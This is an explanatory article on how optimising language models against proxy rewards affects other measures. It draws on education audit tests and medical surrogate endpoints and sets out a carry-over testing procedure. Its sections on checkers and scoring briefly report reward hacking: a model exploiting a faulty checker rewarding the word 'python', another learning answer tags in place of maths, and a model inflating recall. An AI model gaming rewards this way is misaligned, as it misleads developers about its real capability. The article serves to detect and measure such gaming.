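The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside maths, though some of the changes were under one point. Both models got worse at following instructions and spotting false statements, and both scored lower on two tests of when to refuse a request. Gemma had already been instruction-trained and gained much less in maths, so it had less improvement to carry over.

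The two teams also got different results for the same Qwen model. IFEval and HaluEval scores rose slightly in the earlier study but fell by about seven points in this one, and the AIME 2024 score after training was 55.7 in one and 33.1 in the other. The teams trained for different numbers of steps and used different evaluation settings. So a change of a few points on one benchmark, from one trained model, is weak evidence that a skill has improved or declined.

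Reading the outputs helps explain some of the losses. In one ToolUse test, the task was to look up five facts about axolotls. The untrained Qwen model made one correct tool call. The trained model made the same call, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the benchmark marked it wrong.

### How training changes the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by dividing answering into two steps, picking a strategy and then carrying it out. Training on maths changes which strategies the model tends to pick, and this preference spreads to problems that it represents in a similar way.

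Suppose a model facing a new problem sets up equations 50% of the time, checks every case 30% of the time and sorts the data 20% of the time. It never makes a mistake in carrying out a strategy. In training, equations and case-checking work equally well and sorting doesn't work. Under the theory's assumptions, long training with a very small KL penalty eliminates sorting and keeps the other two in their original proportions:

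chance of a suitable strategy after training = P(kept and suitable) / P(kept)

where both probabilities on the right come from the original model. The chance of using equations rises to 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, case-checking rises to 37.5% and sorting falls to zero.

On a test with three problems that require equations and one that requires sorting, training raises average success on a single try from (3 × 50 + 20)/4 = 42.5% to (3 × 62.5 + 0)/4 = 46.9%. With 1,024 tries per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve all four, while the trained model could solve at most three.

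If another base model represented the new problem as similar to different training problems, ones that sorting solved, the same training data would make sorting more likely. Imitation is riskier under this theory because it reinforces only the demonstrated strategies, while reinforcement learning reinforces every strategy that earns the reward. When Qwen and Gemma imitated solutions from a larger Qwen model, Qwen got worse on 10 of the 14 other benchmarks and Gemma got worse on all 14.

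The team looked for such changes by using a language model to classify the strategies in 16 responses per question from each version of Qwen, before and after maths training. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses. These strategies may not have been new, since a sample of 16 can miss strategies that the base model rarely uses.

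The theory shows how the observed results could arise, but the researchers did not use it to predict in advance which benchmark scores would fall. Its proofs also rely on simplifying assumptions, such as that training problems don't affect one another.

### One try and 1,024 tries

If a model solves a problem with probability R on each try, its chance of at least one success in N independent tries is

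1 − (1 − R)^N

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries. Rare successes therefore strongly affect the share of problems solved within many tries, but barely affect single-try accuracy. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen solved before and after maths training.

| Benchmark | One try | Within 1,024 tries |
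|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

Single-try accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, but success within 1,024 tries fell on three. The AIME changes are not evidence of a real difference, because the change on each test comes from two of its 30 questions. On AIME 2024, the base model solved one of those two questions three times in 1,024 tries and the other once. A statistical test gives p = 0.5 for each year. The GPQA result is also hard to interpret, because its questions are multiple-choice and a model that guesses 1,024 times will nearly always pick the right option at least once.

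One programming problem is much stronger evidence that training can eliminate a useful strategy. The task is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 tries, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first. After training on maths and code together, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow. That training still raised single-try accuracy on CodeContests from 19.7% to 31.6%, but success within 1,024 tries fell from 63.1% to 60.5%.

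The figure that matters depends on how people will use the model. Someone who asks a question once benefits from higher single-try accuracy. But a developer who generates many programs and keeps one that passes its tests may get worse results if the model no longer produces rare but correct solutions.

### When random rewards raise the score

A higher score on the rewarded benchmark does not prove that the model learned from the reward. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with several misleading rewards, including one assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the random rewards raised MATH-500 scores by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

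A random reward is uncorrelated with accuracy, so the covariance formula for light optimisation predicts no average change in accuracy. Something else in the training must have raised the score.

One possible explanation is contamination, which occurs when a model's earlier training data contains the test questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation parts of the MATH dataset are so similar. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random and other misleading rewards make the model more likely to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) introduced a benchmark of newly generated calculations, which models could not have memorised.

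The training algorithm may also explain why accuracy can rise when the reward carries no information. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave several algorithms a choice between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while an older algorithm, REINFORCE, did not. If a model's most common way of solving maths problems is also its most accurate, strengthening that method will raise accuracy even with an uninformative reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards, combined with the usual limit on the size of each update, mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

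But random rewards do not help every Qwen model. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for some questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, the rewards on average contained no information about correctness, and the model did not learn. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, attribute such conflicting conclusions to differences in how well the model already suits the task.

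### The same answers under different scoring rules

The size of a gain also depends on the score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning from 2025, including the random-reward study. Most reported starting scores well below Qwen's official figures or those from standardised evaluations. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. Better prompts, sampling settings and methods of extracting answers could therefore have produced such gains without training.

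A small experiment shows how much the method of reading answers can affect the score. A researcher had Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct write 500 answers to school maths problems and told it to put the final answer between two tags. He then scored the same outputs in four ways.

| Rule for counting an answer as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The right number appears anywhere | 38.4% |
| The last number is right | 26.6% |
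| The number between the tags is right | 9.2% |
| A language model finds the final answer, and it is right | 28.0% |

The language model's labels had matched the researcher's on 48 of 50 outputs, so 28% is probably the best estimate. The strictest rule missed most correct answers because the model being tested often left out the tags.

The researcher then used the strictest rule as the proxy reward. Accuracy under that rule rose from 10% to 27%, while the share of outputs with tags rose from 42% to 89%. On a separate set of 50 problems, the language model marked 24 answers correct, compared with 23 before training. Most of the apparent gain in maths therefore came from learning to use the tags. Rewarding the tags alone reduced accuracy under the last-number rule from 22.8% to 2.5%. These training results come from single runs of a very small model, but the scores in the table differ only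 because of the scoring rule.

Widely used scoring software has similar problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. This is more dangerous when the model can learn to trigger the mistake. In one experiment, a model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. Even a reliable check may cover only part of what users want, as when maintainers rejected patches that had passed their tests.

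### Random rewards on new problems

Contamination and scoring rules do not explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its development and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Some versions improved substantially with random rewards, although they could not have memorised the answers.

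To find out why, the team compared a version from the end of general training with one from shortly after the switch to a more specialised mix of data. Both learned from the same written responses and the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With responses from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Because both versions received the same responses, the existing explanation, that random rewards do less harm to an accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce, cannot explain this difference. The effect must also depend on what the model can already do but doesn't yet do consistently.

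Results varied widely between runs. The later version started at 13.5% and reached 57% in its best run with its own responses, about twice the average final score. Reporting only the best of 16 runs would be a form of best-of-n selection and would make random rewards look far more effective than they usually are.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions in training with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% across 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned maths from meaningless questions and random rewards. More likely, training made it use its existing skills more consistently when given that kind of instruction.

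Such a gain is still useful, because the model gets more answers right. But it would be wrong to credit it to the reward for correct answers, or to expect it on tasks the model already handles as well as it can. In the Qwen2.5-Math experiment, rewarding correct answers added only 7.7 points beyond what random rewards achieved, so a random-reward run is a useful control.

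## How do education and medicine check gains on a proxy?

A random-reward run can show how much of a gain comes from the reward, but not whether the score still measures what the developer wants. Schools and medical researchers faced this problem decades before AI developers did, and both developed tests for it.

### A second exam that nobody teaches to

When a school's reputation or funding depends on exam results, the exam score becomes a proxy reward for what pupils know and can do in the subject. Score inflation is any rise in scores beyond what pupils' improvement justifies. In 1951, 25 years before Campbell's law, the test designer E. F. Lindquist warned that widespread use of a test would weaken the link between its scores and the skills it stood for.

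Researchers check for score inflation with an audit test, a second exam of the same subject that carries little or no reward, so teachers have no reason to prepare pupils for it. Koretz (2015) argues in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that because an exam can include only a small sample of a subject, a gain that reflects better knowledge of the whole subject should be matched by a similar gain on another sample. Researchers compare gains rather than score levels, and usually express them in standard deviations of pupils' scores because the two exams have different scales.

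In the United States the audit test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools according to a new state test. NAEP was a good check on the gains because the legislature required the state test to reflect NAEP's content frameworks. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about 0.75 standard deviations on the state test and not at all on NAEP. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron found that after three years, maths gains in the fourth and eighth grades were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Maths had therefore improved, but by much less than the state test scores suggested.

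Kentucky's teachers gave a similar account when surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996). They attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

New York State had a similar discrepancy after it introduced a new test in 2006. In three years, eighth-grade maths scores rose by 0.57 standard deviations on the state test but by 0.08 on NAEP. The gap between Black and white pupils narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations on the state test but hardly changed on NAEP. Score inflation can therefore distort comparisons between groups as well as the overall trend.

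Test scores can become inflated even without formal penalties. The first study to measure this inflation, in 1991, took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no sanctions. Four years after the district changed its test, third-grade maths scores were inflated by half a school year. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a standard handbook, concludes that evidence of a test's validity under low stakes is inadequate when officials use the test to hold schools to account. Similarly, a reward model's accuracy on outputs written before optimisation is inadequate evidence of its accuracy on outputs written after optimisation.

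### Two ways to inflate a score

Koretz separates two kinds of test preparation that raise scores by more than they raise knowledge. In reallocation, teachers move time towards the topics that the exam emphasises. Suppose a course covers algebra and geometry equally, but algebra makes up 80% of the exam. A class that spends more time on algebra gains 10 points in algebra and loses 5 in geometry:

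exam: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7

course: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = +2.5

The exam measured both topics correctly. The inflation of 4.5 points comes entirely from the weights.

In coaching, teachers exploit incidental details of the exam. Questions about Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, because many pupils can't calculate awkward square roots. One preparation book for a Massachusetts exam therefore told pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who does so can answer without knowing the theorem, so even the score for that topic is wrong.

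Reallocation and coaching both have parallels in AI training. The medical model's reward gave little weight to avoiding errors, and the model learned to include more facts while its accuracy fell, which resembles reallocation. The small maths model raised its score by learning to use answer tags, which was in effect coaching.

### When a smaller gain on the audit test is legitimate

Two exams can show different gains because they cover different content. If a state adds probability to its curriculum and its exam, pupils may learn a good deal of probability. An audit test with no probability questions won't measure that learning, and the resulting gap in gains is not evidence that scores on the state exam are inflated.

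Scores on different exams can also diverge when nobody has much reason to teach to them. In the 1970s, Iowa eighth-graders' scores on one test fell nearly twice as fast as the same pupils' scores on another test a year later. Koretz concedes that most studies can't separate inflation from other causes of such gaps, but he argues that a large enough gap makes inflation likely when two tests are meant to support very similar conclusions. In Kentucky, the shared frameworks make differences in content a weak explanation, at least for a gap as wide as the one in reading.

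How large a gap between gains on two tests is acceptable depends on what pupils are meant to learn. After a 2001 federal law made state tests more consequential, an advisory panel argued that any growth on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, partly because the formats differed. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, reject this. Format is seldom part of what anyone wants pupils to learn, so a gain that disappears when the format changes is a sign of trouble, unlike one that disappears because the second exam left out a valued topic.

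The pupils also have to be comparable. Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but the assessment had excluded some pupils with disabilities, which raised doubts about the gain. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher examined how similar pupils had done on the state's own test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The same doubt arises when an AI evaluation drops unanswered prompts.

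### Unfamiliar questions inside the exam

Separate audit tests have practical drawbacks. NAEP covers only three grades and does not run every year, and pupils may not try hard on an exam that doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose including audit questions in the high-stakes exam itself. Some would cover valued content that the exam normally omits. Others would test familiar content in an unfamiliar style, for instance by describing a line in words and asking for its slope when the exam has always used a graph.

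Suppose pupils with no special preparation correctly answer 60% of the ordinary questions and 50% of the planted ones. After three years of preparation, pupils score 80% and 55%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 25, which suggests that much of the gain on the ordinary questions is specific to them.

Designers need to know how much the planted and ordinary questions differed in difficulty before pupils began preparing for the exam, which is hard to establish. If they plant questions in the first year, they can measure this difference directly, but they have to guess which patterns teachers will later exploit. If they wait two or three years, they can study past exams and preparation books to see what pupils have practised, but by then preparation has made the ordinary questions easier. Exam boards also repeat some questions from year to year to keep the scale constant, so preparation for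 those questions shifts the whole scale upwards by an unknown amount. Planting questions late can still show which schools have more score inflation than others, but it may understate the total. Designers can address this by giving both sets of questions to pupils in another state who haven't prepared for the exam. This costs more, and those pupils may have followed a different curriculum or may skip the harder questions.

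*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* describes the first three trials, which used maths tests in three grades where researchers already knew scores were inflated. The planted questions worked as expected in many cases, even though severe biases in the trials made inflation harder to detect.

### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised mortality

Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate endpoint. It is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, used in place of how long or how well patients live. Deaths may be rare or take years, so a trial that measures a surrogate can be smaller and faster.

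In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats also helped patients survive (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

The researchers gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and found that they suppressed the extra beats in 1,727. They randomly assigned these 1,727 patients to continue on an active drug or switch to a placebo, so a drug had already improved the proxy for every patient in the comparison. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

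| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators could not say how the drugs caused the deaths. Their conclusion covered only patients with mild or no symptoms, and they left open whether it applied to others.

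Other surrogates have proved more reliable. Simvastatin lowers cholesterol, and about five years after it went on sale, a trial confirmed that it also reduced cardiovascular disease in people who already had the disease.

### Prentice's criteria

In the year of the first CAST results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. His standard is usually checked through four conditions:

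1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are associated.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth condition requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. An invented example shows how a drug can violate it. Of 1,000 untreated patients, 500 have frequent extra heartbeats. The drug suppresses these beats in 400 of them, which lowers their risk of death by four percentage points and prevents 16 deaths. But it also damages the heart in another way, which raises every patient's risk by four points and causes 40 deaths.

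| Patients | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| With frequent extra beats | 30 deaths among 500 (6%) | 10 deaths among 100 (10%) |
| Without them | 10 deaths among 500 (2%) | 54 deaths among 900 (6%) |
| All | 40 deaths | 64 deaths |

Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die, whether or not they take the drug. The drug makes frequent extra beats less common but increases deaths, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Checking the fourth condition reveals the problem, because among patients without frequent extra beats, 6% of treated patients die, compared with 2% of untreated patients.

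The paradox can have causes other than a side effect. The surrogate may be only a symptom of the disease, in which case suppressing it does no good and any side effect leaves patients worse off. Or a treatment may change the surrogate differently in different patients. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in nine patients out of ten, whose risk hardly depends on it, and raises it by 10 points in the tenth, whose risk depends on it heavily. Average blood pressure then falls by 8 points, but deaths can rise.

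Prentice's conditions are hard to meet. Checking them requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. The fourth requires the treatment to have exactly zero remaining effect on the true outcome once the surrogate is accounted for, and a study that finds no such effect may simply be too small to detect one. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value also loses the benefit of randomisation, because a patient who still has extra heartbeats on a strong drug may be sicker than an untreated patient with the same number. A surrogate that meets the conditions for one drug may also fail them for another with different side effects.

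In an AI evaluation, the fourth condition would require outputs with equal proxy rewards to be equally good on average, whether they come from the original system or the optimised one. For a single prompt, best-of-n always satisfies this condition, because it selects only on the proxy reward. Training may not satisfy it, because training can change anything about the outputs.

Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that the outcome improves. In the earlier example with four answers, each answer's proxy reward fixes its target score, so the fourth condition holds perfectly. But strong optimisation lowers the target score, because the answer with the highest proxy reward doesn't have the highest target score.

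### Effects across many trials

A less demanding approach is to ask whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. A correlation across patients has one point per patient and shows whether people with better surrogate values do better. A correlation across trials has one point per trial, placed by the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Researchers fit a line through these points:

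outcome effect = a + b × surrogate effect + error

The invented heart drug would add a single point, with a better surrogate and a worse outcome, even though the surrogate and the outcome are correlated in the expected direction across patients in both of its groups. With enough trials, researchers can use the line to predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate, and use the scatter around the line to work out the margin of error. They can then calculate how large the effect on the surrogate has to be before they can be confident of any benefit.

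*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) treats changes in US state test scores and NAEP scores as pairs of effects, using a model from meta-analysis that allows for measurement error. Its 327 pairs of two-year changes since 2015 cover two subjects and two grades and exclude the pandemic period. On average, state scores rose by 0.041 standard deviations while NAEP scores fell by 0.008. The estimated correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.61, but it could be as high as 0.87 if year-to-year errors in the state tests' scales are larger than the main analysis assumes.

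The published estimates give a slope of about 0.22, so a state that gains an extra 0.10 standard deviations on its own test is predicted to gain an extra 0.02 on NAEP. The typical prediction error is 0.025, which is smaller than the 0.046 error in NAEP's own measurement of a state's change, which arises because NAEP tests only a sample of pupils. Most of this advantage comes from pulling every estimate towards the national average, since predicting the average change for every state would already give an error of about 0.032.

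These figures also imply that a state would need a two-year gain of about 0.30 standard deviations on its own test, roughly three standard deviations above the average state's gain, to give 95% confidence that its NAEP performance had risen at all. Even with a correlation of 0.61, nearly every individual state's gain can therefore be too small to give that confidence.

Changes in states' scores don't measure the effects of policies, because nobody assigned states to policies at random. They also don't show why state tests and NAEP disagree. Reardon and his co-authors list both closer alignment with state curricula and score inflation as possible causes. The correlation was lower for reading than for maths, perhaps because some state English tests include writing and NAEP's reading test does not.

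### What an AI evaluation can supply

| Method | What it requires | What an AI developer can supply | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate audit test | A second test of the same target that had no part in training, with comparable test-takers | The original and optimised systems can both take it, on identical prompts | Finding a scorer that doesn't share the reward's errors |
| Planted questions | Unfamiliar questions and a starting gap in difficulty | The original system can supply the starting gap at any time | Anticipating what the optimised system has learned to exploit |
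| Prentice's criteria | Surrogate and true outcome for the same cases, with no remaining effect of treatment | Thousands of outputs from both systems, scored on both measures | Showing exact equality, and showing it again for each new training method |
| Effects across trials | Many independent trials with effects of different sizes | Many training runs with different rewards, data and settings | Getting independent runs, and predicting for a new optimiser |

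Developers have an advantage over schools because they can save a copy of the original system and test it on questions written after training. Exam designers who add questions late have to find unprepared pupils elsewhere. But developers are less able than medical researchers to measure the true outcome. CAST could count deaths, whereas a developer who trains a system to write summaries or medical advice usually has only a better judge or more careful human ratings. The first two methods can work with an imperfect second measure like these, but the other two can then only establish how well the proxy reward predicts that measure, not the true outcome.

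Many separately optimised systems can stand in for many trials. Each needs its own baseline, because a correlation between the final scores of different developers' models reflects both the effect of optimisation and differences that existed before it. Runs that share a base model or preference data provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Twenty runs that differ only in their random seed are like twenty trials of one drug, which provide little evidence about a different drug.

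A new optimiser may behave differently from all the earlier ones. For example, the best reward-model benchmark for best-of-n was not the best for reinforcement learning. The relationship between proxy and outcome can also shift when the method appears to stay the same. In *Two Watches*, the correlation between changes in state test results and changes in NAEP results was 0.36 for 2015–17 and 0.76 for 2017–19. The margin of error from past runs covers only the kinds of variation in those runs, so a developer who changes the training method has to measure the outcome again before relying on the relationship estimated from them.

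## How should a carry-over test be run?

A carry-over test compares a system before and after optimisation on measures that the developer chose in advance, and uses controls to rule out other causes of any change. Suppose a software company has an assistant that answers support tickets. The company plans to train it by reinforcement learning, using scores from a judge that rates each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 10.

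### Before training

The company first writes down its target, which is a reply that lets the customer fix the problem and contains nothing false about the product or the refund policy. It then picks at least one measure at each distance from the reward, listed here from closest to most distant, and records what it expects to happen.

| Measure | Expectation |
|---|---|
| Training judge on new tickets | Rises |
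| The same judge model, asked about clarity | Rises |
| Helpfulness score from another company's model | Rises, but by less |
| Replies that contradict the help pages | Rise by no more than 1 percentage point |
| Support staff choosing between old and new replies | Staff prefer the new reply at least 55% of the time |
| Customers who write again within a week about the same problem | Fall |

The 1-point margin for contradictions matters because a test that finds no significant increase may have been too small to detect one. If the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below 1 point, the company can conclude that any increase is tolerably small.

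Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used a margin of this kind. Zhang trained a small coding model twice on the same 250 tasks, with the same random seeds and amount of computation. One version was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests. Before training, Zhang set 1.5 percentage points as the largest difference on new tasks that would count as unimportant. The version trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75, which is within the margin. The weak tests therefore did little harm at this scale, although they inflated the reward by 8.4 points. Zhang also labelled each claim as confirmatory or exploratory, so readers can tell which analyses were planned before the data were collected.

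The company can use a small set of human ratings to forecast the gain from light optimisation. It could have the untrained assistant write four replies to each of 75 tickets and ask three members of staff to rate all 300. If the judge's score and the average staff rating correlate at 0.4 within tickets, and staff ratings have a within-ticket standard deviation of 0.8 points, the first-order forecast is a gain of about 0.10 points at a KL divergence of 0.05. The company should plan for about half of that, because Choi and colleagues got only about half the forecast gain from real training. They also found that coefficients from another dataset were a useful starting point, but that ratings of the developer's own outputs improved the forecast.

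### During training

The company saves 16 checkpoints, one every 25 steps, and has each one answer the same 500 new tickets. It plots every automatic measure against the KL divergence over whole replies. The table gives invented results for the starting model and four checkpoints.

| Step | KL divergence | Training judge | Second judge | Replies with a contradiction | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
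| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 8% | 90 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 8% | 95 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 7% | 110 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 8% | 130 |
| 400 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 12% | 175 |

Comparing only the first and last rows would show the second judge's score rising by 0.5 but would miss the peak at step 200. Contradictions are still at their starting level at step 200 but are well past the margin by step 400. The company should keep the replies as well as the checkpoints so that it can later apply new measures to every stage of training.

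### Separating the reward from the rest of training

The untrained assistant must answer the same tickets with the same instructions, length limit, sampling settings and help pages as the trained one. Otherwise a newly corrected help page or a better prompt could explain the gain. Several of the reinforcement-learning papers from 2025 had this problem because they understated how well their original models performed.

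*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to what the judge rewards. To measure such effects, the company repeats the training with random rewards and changes nothing else. One way to randomise the rewards is to shuffle the judge's real scores among the replies to each ticket, which keeps their spread the same. If the second judge's score rises by 0.8 points in the real runs and by 0.3 in the random ones, about 0.5 points of the gain depends on what the first judge rewarded.

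A constant reward is not a useful control with GRPO. GRPO updates the model only from differences in reward between replies to the same ticket, so a constant reward would leave the starting model unchanged.

The company needs several runs with each reward, because random-reward results varied widely between runs in the experiments by Mao and colleagues. It also has to run the control on its own starting model. In their study, two versions of the same model began at 3.5% accuracy, but in the best run with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

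Random rewards often produce no gain, which makes it easier to attribute a gain to the real reward when one appears. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained software agents on test results plus an extra reward for better behaviour in failed attempts. The agents solved 33.2% of problems, compared with 31.0% when trained on test results alone. When random numbers of the same size replaced the extra reward, they solved 30.9%.

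The tickets should be newer than the starting model, so it cannot have seen them in earlier training. Gupta and Joshi report that gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025. On the older MATH-500 benchmark, the model with the large random-reward gains could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

### Matching replies by length

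At step 200 the assistant's replies are 40 words longer than at the start. To find out how much of the judge's 1.5-point gain comes with the extra length, the company groups replies by length and compares the two versions' scores within each group.

| Length of reply | Starting model | Step 200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 words | 5.5 (75% of replies) | 5.9 (20%) | 0.4 |
| Over 100 words | 7.5 (25%) | 7.9 (80%) | 0.4 |
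| All | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Replies of similar length improved by only 0.4 points. The other 1.1 points come from writing long replies more often.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied this method to three datasets, using length groups 20 tokens wide. The reward gain shrank from 0.82 to 0.02 on general questions, from 0.94 to 0.25 in conversations and from 0.89 to 0.48 on technical questions. The result for general questions is the least certain, because average length had risen from 100 to 230 tokens and few answers from the two versions were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, about 15% of the gain remained instead of 2%.

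They also trained a model that was rewarded only for approaching a target length. On the general questions, simulated human raters preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. A length-only reward is therefore another useful control, although the simulated raters may themselves have favoured long answers.

Regression can adjust for length and formatting without sorting answers into groups. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the adjustment lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), it lowered one trained model's score on hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3, which was still higher than the scores of competing methods for controlling length.

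Matching replies by length can remove part of a real improvement, because a customer may need the extra steps in a longer reply. The company should report the gain before and after matching, and use the human comparison to check whether the added words help.

### An improvement made without the judge

If the second judge's score or the contradiction rate barely changes, the assistant may not have improved on that quality, or the measure may be too insensitive to detect the improvement. The company can check by taking the same measurements on a larger model, or on the original assistant with better help pages, without using the judge to train or select anything. If the larger model halves the contradiction rate and the judge-trained assistant leaves it at 8%, an insensitive measure doesn't explain the judge-trained assistant's result.

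This reference system also shows how the measures normally move together. Suppose the larger model gains 0.5 points from the training judge and 0.4 from the second judge, while the trained assistant gains 1.5 and 0.8. The assistant's score from the training judge has then risen much more than its score from the second judge would predict. The second judge's score may be inflated too, as related metrics were when Pombal and colleagues made the same comparison. The company should therefore also include the contradiction rate and human ratings in the comparison.

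### Giving each measure a turn as the reward

A fuller test uses a grid of rewards and measures. The company trains one version of the assistant on each automatic measure, with the same starting model, tickets and number of steps, then scores every version on all the measures. The gains below are invented and are in standard deviations.

| Training reward | Helpfulness judge | Agreement with help pages | Predicted chance of solving the problem |
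|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judge | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Agreement with help pages | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Predicted chance of solving the problem | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

Every measure rises on the diagonal, where the same measure is used for training and evaluation, so the −0.1 in the first row isn't due to a measure that training cannot raise. The other cells show carry-over, which can depend on which measure is used for training. Training on agreement with the help pages makes replies more helpful according to the judge, but training on the judge's score doesn't improve agreement.

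Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a grid with 11 metrics in *CellRFT*, on a model that predicts how cells respond when researchers alter a gene. Every reward raised its own metric, and most lowered some of the others. Only one reward, the overlap between the predicted and actual sets of affected genes, raised all 11. Gains often carried over more in one direction than the other. For example, two metrics used different distance measures to test whether a prediction could be matched to the right genetic change, and training on the first improved the second more than training on the second improved the first.

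The grid can also reveal a reward that is easy to exploit. Recall, the share of truly affected genes that the model finds, conflicted most with the other metrics. When Yan and colleagues included it in a mixture of four rewards, recall rose from 0.382 to 0.833, but precision fell below its starting level. A model can produce this pattern by flagging far more genes. Without recall, the other three rewards improved 10 of the 11 metrics.

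Averaging all 11 rewards by category improved every metric in the grid. Three further metrics that were not in the reward also improved, which is better evidence of carry-over. Applying the method to a second version of the model, which had more pretraining, lowered three of the rewarded metrics. A grid's results may therefore not apply to another starting model.

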